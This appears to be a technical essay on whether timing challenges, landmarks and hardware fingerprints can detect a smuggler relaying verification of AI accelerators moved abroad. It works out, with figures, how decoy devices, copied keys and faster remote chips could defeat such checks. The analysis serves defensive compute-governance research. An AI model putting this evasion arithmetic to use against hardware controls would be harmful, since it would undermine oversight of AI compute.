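Replies to the first random number took 53 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 13. Replies to the second and third took 40 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 16. Response time depended mostly on the distance between card and reader. A couple of centimetres of air can't delay a radio signal noticeably, so the card itself must have been slower when it was further away.

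Radu and colleagues then relayed the exchange ten times. The slowest direct reply had taken 79.6 milliseconds, but three relayed replies were faster, at 67.8, 74.7 and 77.1 milliseconds. A time limit that accepted every direct reply would therefore have missed three of the ten relays. With so few trials, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Retries would increase a relay's chance of getting through, to 66 per cent if it had three attempts, each with an independent 30 per cent chance.

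The equipment in the relay test added about 17 milliseconds to every measurement, which puts the honest average for the first reply at roughly 70 milliseconds. Lowering the limit enough to catch the fastest relay would also have rejected a large share of honest cards.

Mastercard replied that newer cards would be faster and therefore much harder to relay, and that the retries also give honest customers a chance to move a badly placed card. Both points are reasonable, but six years after the protection entered the specifications, Radu and colleagues could find no bank-issued card that had it, so they tested a vendor's prototype.

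Radu and colleagues solved this by timing a simpler step. When a card first makes contact with a reader, its chip answers some low-level commands with hardly any processing. One such reply took 1.12 milliseconds, and the fastest and slowest replies differed by only 2.4 microseconds, wherever the card was. Radu and colleagues moved the exchange of random numbers to this stage. In 30 runs of their prototype, the exchange took 1.116 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 microseconds. The card's later signature covers both random numbers, which ties the timed step to the payment.

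Visa had proposed a defence that also used the low-level stage but didn't measure time. The card signs an identifier that it sent on first contact, on the assumption that an attacker's phone can't imitate that identifier. Radu and colleagues imitated it with a modified phone. The signature was valid, and without a time limit the attacker could take as long as necessary to set up the imitation.

Radu and colleagues designed their timed exchange to stop relays built from ordinary hardware, and they acknowledge that a relay could in theory forward the radio signal without first decoding the message. *PURE* (2024) reports that existing countermeasures, including Mastercard's, fail against relays of that kind. Its own method measures distance directly, using the ultra-wideband radio in recent smartphones. The prototype limited the relay to about 50 centimetres and added 41 milliseconds to a payment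 that takes about 630.

### The cuckoo attack

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a secret key. The TPM can sign a "quote", a statement about the software the computer has loaded. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008) pointed out that users have no standard way of knowing which TPM has signed a quote. Malicious software on a user's computer can forward a request for a quote to the attacker's own machine, whose TPM will return a valid one. Parno called this a cuckoo attack and found no fully satisfying solution.

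In *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), Fink, Sherman and colleagues studied an attack closer to the smuggler's relay. The attacker captures the genuine computer and puts an impostor in its place. When a user asks for proof of the computer's integrity, the impostor forwards the request to the genuine computer over a fast link. Fink and colleagues designed a protocol that detects the impostor by timing these proofs, called quotes.

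A TPM quote is slow. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) cites measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one. If the captive machine is in the same building, the link might add 0.1 milliseconds, or 0.02 per cent of the physical TPM's time. Over 1,000 kilometres of fibre, it would add 10 milliseconds, or 1.8 per cent. The same delay would be harder to notice in a 2.9-second computation, where it is 0.3 per cent.

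Another advantage for the verifier of a TPM is that only the captive TPM has the right key, so the attacker can't run the job on a faster model, whereas a smuggler can do so with an ordinary computation.

A relay can also deceive someone checking an enclave, a protected area where a processor runs code that the rest of the computer cannot read. Intel's version is called SGX. In ProximiTEE (2020), Dhar and colleagues attached a small trusted device to the computer to check whether the enclave was nearby. The device sits next to the processor, so its messages to the enclave don't cross the internet, where delays could hide a relay.

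Dhar and colleagues also considered an attacker who has obtained leaked SGX keys and imitates an enclave on the target computer. The fake enclave is in the same position as the decoy, and measuring distance does not expose it. They instead had to start the whole computer from the trusted device so that no malicious software could be running.

For a data centre abroad, the equivalent would be a trusted device plugged into each server. An inspector would have to install it and later confirm that nobody had moved it, which would remove much of the convenience of checking chips remotely.

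### When the relay buys computing power

Unlike a thief relaying a payment, who needs access to someone else's key, the decoy already has the key and needs computing power. Researchers have studied this problem as a "proxy attack" on software-based attestation, in which a verifier tests whether a device is running the right program by asking it to compute a checksum of its own memory. Malicious software can hide from the checksum only by doing extra work, so a late answer is a sign of tampering. In a proxy attack, the device forwards the challenge to another device that can compute the right answer in time (Delgado-Lozano, Martínez-Rodríguez and colleagues, *Attestation Waves*, 2021).

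Li, McCune and Perrig are credited with the fullest treatment of relay attacks. Their VIPER system (2011) lets a computer's main processor check the software on a peripheral, such as a network card, by timing how long it takes to calculate a checksum. The card's processor is weak, so a compromised card could cheat by forwarding the test to a faster computer elsewhere. The main processor reaches the card over an internal connection, but the card can reach the faster computer only over a network. VIPER can therefore keep the timed exchanges so short that a trip over the network adds a noticeable delay. A verifier hundreds of kilometres from the chip doesn't have that advantage, because its own messages also have to cross a network.

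### Why longer tests catch malware but not relays

*New Results for Timing-Based Attestation* (Kovah et al., 2012) reports the most encouraging result for remote timing. The system it describes detected tampering across six hops of a company network, even though the attacker's software slowed the check by only 1.7 per cent on average. On a 2.9-second challenge, 1.7 per cent would be 49 milliseconds, which is enough time for a relay over thousands of kilometres.

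But the extra time in their test grows with the length of the computation. InfoconDB's *No More Hooks*, a summary of a talk on this technique, explains that the attacker needs a few extra instructions each time the program repeats a loop. The program repeats it so many times that the total delay can be measured remotely. If network jitter hides the delay, the verifier can run more loops. A one-second check would show a delay of 17 milliseconds, and a ten-second check would show 170 milliseconds.

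A relay between Tokyo and Shanghai adds 12 to 23 milliseconds, whether the computation takes one second or ten. Timing differences between honest chips grow with the length of the computation, so a longer challenge makes the relay harder to detect.

The system Kovah worked on at MITRE assumes that the verifier knows the client's hardware and that nobody can write a faster version of the self-check (MITRE, 2012). The first assumption fails if a helper with a better processor runs the self-check for the client, because the verifier's expected time is then for the wrong machine.

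### A GPU checked from inside the server

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, applied the method to GPUs and built a working version for Nvidia's A100. The verifier sends the GPU random challenges, and the GPU calculates a checksum from them and the checksum program's own code. The computation keeps as much of the chip as possible busy, so that any extra work would slow it down. The program must also be as fast as anyone can make it, or an attacker could write a faster one and use the time saved to cheat.

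This looks a lot like a performance challenge, but the verifier runs in an SGX enclave on the main processor of the GPU's own machine. A message between the verifier and the GPU takes about half a microsecond. The fastest possible relay over 100 kilometres adds 670 microseconds, more than a thousand times as much.

SAGE relies on assumptions to rule out outside help. The verifier knows the GPU's model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed. If the server contains several GPUs, the check runs on the fastest, so that none of the others could do the work sooner. This does not rule out help from a newer GPU in another building, which might compute the answer quickly enough to make up for the network delay.

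SAGE could still help with location, because the enclave would act as a landmark right beside the GPU. But the distant verifier would then have to locate the enclave, which it can recognise only by a key. Ivanov and colleagues avoided relying on secrets built into the GPU, noting that attackers have extracted such secrets before, but their verifier still depends on the processor's secrets being safe.

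### A faster disk can pay for distance

GeoProof, which Albeshri, Boyd and González Nieto proposed in 2012, applies the same arithmetic as the performance challenge to stored data. It is meant to show a customer whether a cloud company keeps a file in the promised data centre. A tamper-resistant device on the company's local network requests randomly chosen pieces of the file and times the answers. The company could keep the file elsewhere and fetch each piece on request, but the answers would then take longer.

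The time limit has to allow for reading a disk. Suppose the verifier allows 13 milliseconds, the time an ordinary hard disk needs. A company with a 5-millisecond disk has 8 milliseconds left, enough to fetch the data over fibre from 800 kilometres away. With a 0.1-millisecond solid-state drive, the distance rises to almost 1,300 kilometres. The test could therefore become useless just because storage has improved since the verifier chose the limit.

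A verifier could lower the time limit as disks improve, but honest companies with old disks would then fail. Performance challenges have the same problem with older accelerators. GeoProof's timed step is short, though, so replacing a 13-millisecond disk can save at most 13 milliseconds, whereas a newer accelerator can save over a second on a performance challenge.

### Borrowed attestation in 2026

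Relays also succeed against newer systems, most of which do not use timing. Remote attestation lets a distant user check what software a protected processor is running. Attested TLS adds this check to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections, to assure the user that the connection ends at the machine that supplied the evidence.

In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to test designs that exchange the evidence while the connection is being set up. All five of their examples were vulnerable to relays. One was Meta's AI system, whose security the firm Trail of Bits had reviewed extensively, though without formal methods. Sardar and colleagues presented the results at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet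 standards, and recommended sending the evidence after the connection is in place.

In the relay Sakurai describes, the attacker connects to the genuine machine, obtains its evidence, and presents that evidence to the user over a separate connection. Sakurai argues that the better designs fail only if a private key has also leaked, which would make the attack less general than Sardar and colleagues' list suggests.

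Improving attested TLS would not expose a decoy in either case. Attested TLS ties the evidence to a connection, and the decoy has the device key, so it can be the legitimate endpoint of that connection.

### Do stolen keys make a GPU relay realistic?

The TEE.fail attack of 2025 is evidence that attackers can extract keys like this. According to Sakurai, someone with physical access to a server can use the attack to get the attestation keys of Intel's protected processors and then forge their reports. The attack works by observing traffic between the processor and its main memory. The H100's key is on the GPU die, so TEE.fail does not show that anyone can copy it. But the attack does make SAGE's trusted enclave less reliable in a building that the smuggler controls.

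The TEE.fail researchers also said that stolen processor keys compromise Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. An attacker might combine a forged processor report with a genuine report from a GPU in another machine if nothing tied the two together. Sakurai's account of TEE.fail does not mention combining reports this way. Even if the method works, presenting a borrowed report is easier than returning a heavy computation before a deadline.

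Sakurai's own system, TEE Anchor, uses certificates to detect relayed evidence. An organisation such as a cloud provider signs the unique identity number of every processor it manages. The user compares that number with the one in the attestation report. A report from another machine fails because its number is different, even if the attacker has stolen that machine's attestation key. The check adds about five milliseconds and needs no new hardware.

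*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared secret instead. Two enclaves derive the same key only if they are on the same machine and have the same signer. Evidence from another machine fails because the enclave that produced it has a different key.

Neither approach would stop the smuggler's relay. TEE Anchor assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, but here the suspect is the organisation that owns the chip. It could move the chip and leave the certificate in force. A relay to the registered chip would also return the right identity number. PRA-TLS needs its keys to stay inside the processor, just as the device key was supposed to stay inside the accelerator.

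Decentralised compute markets, in which strangers rent computers to one another, have a similar trust problem, since a seller could advertise a machine he doesn't have. The 2026 papers report no case of a relayed GPU check in such a market. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which combines technical evidence with inspection to keep a shared register of processors and their physical locations for participants who don't trust one another. To add a machine, members may have to see it in person or fit it with a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority must approve the entry.

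### What carries over to accelerators on the internet?

The timed steps in these experiments take from about a millisecond to tens of milliseconds, while a performance challenge takes seconds. The next table converts the variation in these times into the distance a relay could cover at the speed of light in a vacuum. For the challenge, it assumes that chips differ by 1 per cent.

| Timed step | Typical time | Variation or slack | Distance it hides |
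|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level card exchange (Radu and colleagues) | 1.1 ms | 0.0023 ms | 0.35 km |
| Commercial card check (Kuhn) | 1.6 ms | 0.1–0.2 ms | 15–30 km |
| Mastercard test card (Radu and colleagues) | 40–53 ms | 13–16 ms | 2,000–2,400 km |
| 2.9-second performance challenge | 2,900 ms | 29 ms | 4,350 km |

The challenge's timing varies much less, relative to its length, than that of the Mastercard test card, whose standard deviation was 25 to 39 per cent of its average time. But the challenge takes so long that its variation can still hide a longer relay distance. Even if accelerators were as consistent as the low-level card exchange, at about 0.2 per cent, the variation over 2.9 seconds would be 6 milliseconds, enough to hide 900 kilometres.

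The disagreement over Mastercard's method shows the risk of setting a deadline from laboratory tests, because the method looked secure until somebody moved the card by two centimetres. Power limits, cooling and other work on the chip can similarly change an accelerator's timing. A verifier who measured only new H100s at full power in a cool room would underestimate how much honest chips' timings vary and set the deadline too tight, then probably have to relax it after honest owners complained.

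A landmark verifying an accelerator can repeat its test for months, whereas a shop's card reader gets at most three attempts because the customer is waiting. But a payment thief has to use the victim's card, so he is much less able than a smuggler to make up for the relay delay with faster hardware.

None of these experiments relayed a heavy GPU computation over a long distance and measured how often the verifier detected it. Researchers could learn most of this without building a relay. They could run the challenge on H100s in several data centres, delay a random half of the replies by 12 or 23 milliseconds, and test whether a verifier can tell which were delayed. This would give the rates of missed relays and false alarms for a relay from Tokyo to Shanghai, assuming the smuggler's accelerator is no faster than an H100. To estimate how much time a faster accelerator would save, they would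 have to run the same challenge on the fastest ones a smuggler could buy.

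## Can the challenge be redesigned so that forwarding it costs more time?

A relay from Tokyo to Shanghai is hard to notice because it adds 12 to 23 milliseconds only once, to a computation that takes seconds. The verifier could redesign the challenge so that the relay adds this delay many times, or has to carry far more than a nonce and a digest. The verifier could also move its clock into the data centre.

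### One long chain of steps

Making the computation more strictly sequential doesn't help. Monfared and colleagues use a chain in which the chip starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, about a million times, modulo a very large number. Each step needs the previous result, and there is no known shortcut for anyone who can't factor the modulus. A short proof lets the verifier check the final result quickly.

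A smuggler can't divide such a chain among several chips, but his remote accelerator can run all million steps without further communication, so the relay still carries only one nonce in and one answer out. The 2.9-second program by Tee and Happel also needs only one exchange. It has many rounds in which parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, but a single seed determines all of them.

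A single chain also leaves most of the accelerator idle, and an ordinary processor can run it at least as fast, so Monfared and colleagues run up to 256 chains at once. Using many chains partly restores an attacker's ability to divide the work. If the chains compete for the same circuits, eight GPUs running 32 chains each will finish sooner than one GPU running all 256.

Requiring a signature from the device key after every few steps, with each signature feeding into the next step, would multiply the relay's delay only if the decoy alone had the key. Each signature would then need a round trip between the decoy and the accelerator, and 100 signatures would add at least 1.17 seconds between Tokyo and Shanghai. But a smuggler who can copy the key into a decoy can also keep a copy next to the remote accelerator, which may still have the original if it is the registered chip. The remote site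 can then do all the computing and signing, and the relay again adds its delay only once.

### Many rounds, each with a fresh nonce

Forwarding adds a delay in every round if the accelerator needs a new message from the landmark before it can continue. The landmark sends a nonce and waits for the chip's short answer before sending the next one. Each nonce has to be random. If the chip could derive it from the previous answer, or if the landmark sent all the nonces together, the remote accelerator could work through the rounds without waiting.

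Suppose the verifier divides 2.9 seconds of computing into such rounds and has to allow for a 5 per cent difference in speed, or 145 milliseconds. A relay over 100 kilometres of glass fibre adds 1 millisecond to each round. With 145 rounds of 20 milliseconds, the total relay delay equals the allowance, so the verifier needs more than 145 rounds to detect the relay.

In general, if each round takes *c* milliseconds to compute and the speed is uncertain by a fraction *u*, the relay stands out when

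relay delay per round > *u* × *c*

Shortening each round makes a relay easier to detect, but adding rounds of the same length does not, because the relay delay and the speed allowance both grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The next table uses a deadline 5 per cent above the honest computing time, excludes network jitter, and converts the time available to a relay into distance at the speed of light in a vacuum. The last two columns apply to a remote accelerator that is faster than the registered chip.

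| Computing time per round | Rounds in 2.9 s | Distance hidden, same speed | Distance hidden, 2.4 times as fast | Distance hidden, infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 ms | 1 | anywhere on Earth | anywhere on Earth | anywhere on Earth |
| 100 ms | 29 | 750 km | 9,500 km | 15,750 km |
| 20 ms | 145 | 150 km | 1,900 km | 3,150 km |
| 1 ms | 2,900 | 7.5 km | 95 km | 158 km |

The last column shows the main advantage of short rounds. A faster accelerator can save at most the whole computing time of a round, so a verifier who doesn't know what hardware the smuggler owns can simply assume that the computation takes no time. If a correct answer arrives *T* milliseconds after the landmark sent the nonce, then

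distance from the landmark to the accelerator ≤ 150 km × *T*

This limit is useless for a 2.9-second challenge. But if a round takes 1 millisecond and the landmark is 50 kilometres of fibre from the chip, *T* is about 1.5 milliseconds, and the device that computed the answer must be within 225 kilometres of the landmark. An attacker cannot get around the limit by using a private line or by replying slowly to pings, since the verifier no longer subtracts a ping time.

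Ivanov and colleagues suggest the same remedy for their GPU check, SAGE. They would shorten the computation until the deadline is below the network delay to any other host, and repeat the challenge often. The run they measured on an A100 is far too long for that, averaging 494.1 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 0.9, against a deadline of 496.4. The 2.3 milliseconds between the average and the deadline is enough time to relay the challenge to a GPU 345 kilometres away, even if that GPU is no faster. To exclude every GPU more than 100 kilometres away, the run would have to take less than 0.67 milliseconds, or about 135 of its 100,000 loops. They did not test a version that short.

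### What each round costs an honest chip

An honest chip also has to wait for a message to travel to the landmark and back in every round. If the landmark were in Osaka, a chip in Tokyo would wait an extra 1.35 seconds over 145 rounds, or 27 seconds over 2,900 rounds. A landmark 50 kilometres away would reduce these figures to 0.07 and 1.45 seconds.

The wait also weakens the distance limit. With 1-millisecond rounds timed from Osaka, *T* is at least 10.3 milliseconds and the limit is 1,550 kilometres, which is far enough to include Shanghai. Short rounds therefore need nearby landmarks, just as pings do. Alpay and Alpay narrowed one GPU's location to 79 kilometres in a region with many landmarks, but they could narrow another's only to 298 kilometres because its nearest reliable landmark was further away.

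Jitter matters if the verifier adds up the times of all rounds. If jitter has a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds per round and is independent between rounds, the total over 145 rounds has a standard deviation of 2 × √145, or 24 milliseconds. If the verifier allows three standard deviations on top of the 145 milliseconds it already allows for speed, the shortest relay it can detect rises from 100 to 150 kilometres of glass fibre. Ten times as many rounds would reduce this to about 116 kilometres, but no number of rounds would bring it below 100.

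A detour in the route slows every round by the same amount, as a relay would. The distance limit is safer here because, as with pings, the verifier needs only one fast reply. That reply must be correct, and no weaker hardware could have computed it in that time.

Checking the answers does not have to slow the test. The landmark can send the next nonce as soon as it receives an answer, and the verifier can check all the answers afterwards. Checking the answers can take much longer than computing them. Ivanov and colleagues needed 21.6 seconds on one server processor and 102 seconds on another to check half a second of GPU work.

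Matrix multiplication is easier to check. Monfared and colleagues use a method due to Freivalds, in which the verifier multiplies the claimed product by a random vector and compares the result with that of multiplying the same vector by the original matrices in turn. If the arithmetic is exact, each repetition catches a wrong product at least half the time. The verifier needs the whole product, which could be hundreds of megabytes, but the chip could return only a digest during each timed round and later send the full products for a few rounds that the verifier picks at random.

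Even with short rounds, the smuggler can forward challenges almost no distance by keeping one real accelerator at the declared site and using it to answer for several chips that he has moved. To prevent this, the verifier has to test all the chips at a site at the same moment.

### Why a round can't be arbitrarily short

The rounds also have to be heavy enough to expose a decoy that works alone. If the decoy's own chip is *k* times slower than the registered one, its answer is (*k* − 1)*c* milliseconds late. To notice this in a single round despite a network allowance of *J* milliseconds, the verifier needs

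*c* > *J* / (*k* − 1)

With an allowance of 1 millisecond, a round needs at least 0.25 milliseconds of H100 work to expose a chip with a fifth of the H100's speed, and at least 2 milliseconds to expose one with two-thirds of that speed. A processor a thousand times slower than the H100 would be late even if the round contained only about a microsecond of H100 work, although a GPU typically takes several microseconds just to start a program.

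The network allowance also helps the relay. If a round takes an H100 2 milliseconds and the remote chip is 2.4 times as fast, the remote chip saves 1.17 milliseconds. Together with the allowance, that leaves enough time to relay the round to a chip 325 kilometres away. Shortening the round further gains little, because the allowance alone leaves enough time to reach a chip 150 kilometres away.

Arithmetic challenges have a workable range of durations. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows takes about 1.1 trillion operations, which an H100 can do in little more than a millisecond. A chip with a seventh of its arithmetic speed, such as the H20, would be about 7 milliseconds late. The hardest decoy to exclude is an older accelerator that is not much slower than the registered chip.

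The conflict is worse if the verifier wants the chip to read its entire memory, to show that the memory is all there as well as fast. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so a full read takes about 24 milliseconds. A 5 per cent difference in speed changes that by 1.2 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay over about 120 kilometres of glass fibre, or 180 kilometres at vacuum speed. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second and would finish the same read 7.2 milliseconds earlier, enough to hide a relay over almost 1,100 kilometres at vacuum speed. The real difference between H100s may be much smaller than 5 per cent, because memory-bound programs run so steadily, but the H200 would still finish earlier.

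### Does the data have to be in the accelerator's memory?

Monfared and colleagues built a test of whether a large block of data is really in a GPU's own fast memory. It works as follows:

1. The verifier has the GPU store a 60-gigabyte block of random data, which nobody can compress.
2. It waits for a random time of up to 120 seconds, so that the owner cannot predict when the test will come.
3. It sends fresh nonces, which the network card can write directly into the GPU's memory.
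4. The GPU runs many copies of a memory-hungry hash function, whose output depends on the nonces and the stored block.
5. It combines the outputs into one digest and returns it.
6. The verifier checks the digest and the elapsed time.

If the owner has moved the block to the server's main memory to make room for other work, the GPU has to fetch the data over a much slower connection. In 550 tests on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, and the two sets of times did not overlap. The difference was still clear when the test ran remotely. The reply was also visibly late when a 72-billion-parameter language model took up so much memory that part of the block no longer fitted.

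The test uses little power because it runs only occasionally, and Monfared and colleagues found a negligible effect on the speed of a language model running alongside it. But the block occupies three-quarters of an H100's memory, so an honest owner could not run large models on the chip between tests.

None of this stops the relay, because the decoy can forward the block to the remote accelerator before timing starts. When the nonces arrive, the decoy forwards them too, and the remote accelerator computes the digest from the block in its own fast memory. Random timing doesn't help, because the remote accelerator keeps the block there throughout.

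The large gap between the two sets of times makes the test reliable, but it also leaves enough time for a relay, so the test cannot show where the accelerator is. A deadline halfway between the two sets would leave about 175 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel through glass fibre to an accelerator 17,500 kilometres away and back.

Monfared and colleagues allow for this by adding a check based on small rounding differences between GPU models, which prevents the owner from outsourcing the work to a different model. They call outsourcing it to an identical GPU "acceptable under our threat model". That is reasonable for monitoring how busy a GPU is, but they also mention location estimation as a possible application, where forwarding the work to an identical GPU elsewhere is the attack to be prevented.

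### Asking for random pieces of stored data

One way to avoid the conflict over length is to do the slow part in advance and time only a quick question about it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents protocols of this kind for small devices such as sensors. The device proves that it has erased its memory, and any malware in it, by filling the memory with new random data. The verifier then asks for one random block per round and times each reply.

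According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), all software-based erasure protocols up to 2019 assumed that nobody could help the device during the test. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) proves that no such protocol is secure if a distant helper is unrestricted. Bursuc and colleagues proved that a protocol can be secure if the helper is too far away to answer within a round. They credit earlier work with the idea of using several rounds with less computation in each.

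The device has to store nearly everything to pass. If it leaves out a tenth of the blocks and cannot recompute them in time, it passes 100 rounds with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Each question has to be drawn from the whole memory. In an earlier protocol, each question depended on the previous ones, and Bursuc and colleagues point out that a cheating device could work out which data it would never need again, delete it, and still reply fast enough in every round to avoid detection.

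Applied to an accelerator, this test would give strong evidence that 60 or 80 gigabytes of data are near the landmark. But a decoy can keep that much data in ordinary memory and look up a block in about a microsecond, so the test doesn't measure computing power.

The verifier can make the answer in each round depend on more data, such as a gigabyte from random places in the block. An H100 needs about 0.3 milliseconds to read that much, and a good server processor, with a fifth of the memory speed, needs about 1.5. A relay over 100 kilometres adds at least 0.67 milliseconds, so a nearby verifier could in principle detect both the relay and the slower processor. However, five servers that each hold a fifth of the block could read their parts simultaneously and match the H100. The smuggler would have to leave a small rack of equipment at the site instead of one cheap device, but he could still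 take the accelerator.

### Sending the data during the test

In the designs above, the relay has to carry only short messages during the timed test. The verifier could instead stream a large amount of random data to the chip in that time and ask for an answer that depends on all of it.

Streaming a large challenge adds to a relay's delay only if the relay's line is slower than the verifier's, because the decoy can forward the data as it arrives. Suppose the verifier sends 10 gigabytes at 10 gigabits per second, which takes 8 seconds. If the decoy's line to the remote accelerator is equally fast, the answer is late by the usual 12 to 23 milliseconds between Tokyo and Shanghai. If that line carries only 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes 80 seconds and the answer is 72 seconds late, which exposes the relay.

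An honest chip behind a 1-gigabit line would be just as late. The verifier would have to know each site's connection speed, and an owner who understated it would gain time for a relay. The verifier would also need an average of 741 gigabits per second of bandwidth to send 80 gigabytes to each of 100,000 chips once a day.

To avoid sending so much data, the verifier can send a short seed from which the device generates the data. Bursuc and colleagues do this in their second protocol, where each piece of data depends on others in a way that makes missing pieces slow to recompute. However, using a seed removes the delay that streaming the data would impose on a relay, because the decoy can forward the seed in microseconds.

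Microwave links probably carry too little data for streaming, so an attacker would probably have to use ordinary glass fibre. That would raise the minimum relay delay between Tokyo and Shanghai from 11.7 to 17.6 milliseconds.

### A trusted verifier inside the data centre

Almost every design works better when the landmarks are nearby, and the nearest place to put one is in the data centre itself. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a review of the field, concludes that timing-based checks of a device's software require the verifier to be within one network hop of the device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes AI hardware with stronger physical protection for its keys, notes that another device of the same kind could serve as the landmark. A landmark very close to the chip could make the measurement very precise.

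Timing the challenge from inside the same building cuts message times to microseconds and removes internet jitter and detours, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in computing time. SAGE's verifier was in the same server as the GPU, and its deadline still left enough time for a relay over hundreds of kilometres. With a 2.9-second challenge and a 5 per cent allowance, a landmark in the next rack is no better at detecting a relay than one in the next city.

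The on-site verifier therefore needs short rounds as well. If a round takes 0.1 milliseconds and the deadline is 5 per cent longer than that, even an infinitely fast accelerator has to be within 16 kilometres to answer in time. With rounds this short, the time a GPU takes to receive a message and start a program matters, and nobody seems to have measured how much it varies across thousands of honest chips.

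An on-site verifier can also stream data much faster. The connection between a GPU and its server carries about 64 gigabytes a second in current machines. To keep up, a relay would need a link to the remote site with a capacity of more than 500 gigabits a second.

A smuggler could move the local device along with the chips, so the distant verifier has to locate the device using the device's own key, as it would SAGE's enclave. A purpose-built device may be easier to protect than a GPU, since it can erase its key when someone opens it. But inspectors would still have to check the seals and replace devices that fail, in buildings owned by the people under suspicion.

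Even an intact box can monitor only the connector it is plugged into. The server may have a second network card, with a cable that leads out of the building to the remote accelerator. Short rounds limit how long that cable can be, but with a long challenge, someone would have to make sure that no such cable exists.

For a long challenge, an inspector could disconnect the server from everything except the box until the test is over. This restores the isolation that older erasure protocols assumed and leaves no path for a relay, however fast the remote accelerator is. Bursuc and colleagues call isolation cumbersome because it means closing every channel, including radio, for example by jamming or with a signal-blocking metal enclosure. In a data centre, the inspector would also have to trace every cable from the server and interrupt the owner's work for each test.

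## Does a hardware fingerprint stop the relay?

A hardware fingerprint, produced by a circuit called a physically unclonable function (PUF), would stop a smuggler from answering the challenge with whichever accelerator he likes. If the verifier accepts only the registered chip's result, he can't pass by copying the device key, substituting a newer accelerator, or using one real chip left at the site to answer for several that are gone.

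But the smuggler still has the registered chip. He can forward the challenge to it, wherever it is, and return its genuine fingerprint. Timing again determines whether the verifier notices.

### A race inside the chip

Tee and Happel propose using fingerprints instead of keys. Before a chip is sold, someone the verifier trusts runs a fingerprinting program on it with many random seeds and records the results. Later the verifier sends one of those seeds and compares the chip's answer with the record.

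Their program records the order in which an H200's 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, reach a shared counter. In each round, one thread on each unit waits for a short time that depends on the seed, then reads the counter and adds one to it. The number it reads is its place in the order. Tiny hardware differences affect this order, and the places from many rounds together form the fingerprint.

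Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times per chip with each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten runs as the record and the other two as tests, and matched each test run to the closest record. This identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they identified the right chip every time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

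A verifier's task is harder than picking the closest of 24 records. A chip that nobody registered also has a closest record, so the verifier needs a threshold for how close a match must be. Results from the same chip occasionally differed a lot, so a strict threshold would reject some genuine chips. Tee and Happel give no error rates for a threshold.

They also say the method needs testing on many more chips. The program builds on *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, in which Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) could pick the right device out of 500 only 70 per cent of the time. A verifier's task is easier, because it knows which chip it expects and doesn't have to search the whole pool. If every mistake came from one of the other 499 devices matching better by chance, independently of the rest, any particular wrong device would match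 better about once in 1,400 attempts.

Stability is another open question. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes of temperature. Hohentanner and colleagues found that accuracy held up under various conditions, but an older method, *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022), did worse. It identified computers from a web page by timing small drawing tasks on their GPUs. When the researchers swapped the processors of two otherwise identical computers, the fingerprint moved with the processor, which showed that the pattern was in the silicon. But accuracy on that group of ten machines fell from 93 per cent to about 50 after a restart. Some machines' fingerprints stayed the same, while others' changed after every restart.

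### The supply of seeds

The verifier can't compute the right answer on its own accelerator, as it could for an ordinary challenge, so it needs a recorded answer for every seed it will send. One seed a day for five years is 1,825 seeds. At 2.9 seconds per run, running each seed once takes about an hour and a half. Running each seed eight times, as in the test, would take almost 12 hours per chip.

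The list of seeds also has to stay secret. A smuggler who obtained it could run every seed on the chip before moving it, and the decoy could then return the stored results without any relay.

Sadeghi, Schulz and Wachsmann (2011), in *Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions*, faced the same shortage with small devices such as sensors. They suggested that the verifier could collect more answers from the device over an encrypted channel after each successful check. This would be risky here because a decoy that relayed the check would also relay the collection of new answers, and could keep a copy of them for later.

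### A map of memory delays

Alpay and Alpay use their map of memory delays as the fingerprint. The map has a row for each streaming multiprocessor and a column for each memory location.

The map is very stable. Alpay and Alpay made 358 maps of an RTX 5090 while keeping it under full load for six hours. The delays typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 per cent of the average delay, and every map's correlation with the first was above 0.9997.

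There is less evidence that the map distinguishes chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rented five GPUs, each a different model, and tested identification on two, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000. Their classifier never confused the two, but a verifier could tell them apart by counting their multiprocessors (170 and 188). For chips of the same model, they rely on earlier research.

Alpay and Başaran (2026) ran a better test in a companion study, *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*. They compared two L40s with almost identical average delays, 277.5 and 277.8 cycles. The two latency maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the chips apart every time. Alpay and Başaran caution that two chips can't show how much fingerprints differ across a population.

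The map's stability is also a weakness, because a smuggler's decoy could return a stored copy. Tee and Happel's fingerprint, by contrast, changes with every seed. The copy wouldn't need much storage. The L40 map contains over 36,000 delays (142 × 256), but a simple formula with about 800 numbers reproduces 98 per cent of the variation. The machine also reports the delays itself, and the verifier can't measure them independently.

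### The network test and the map can come from different places

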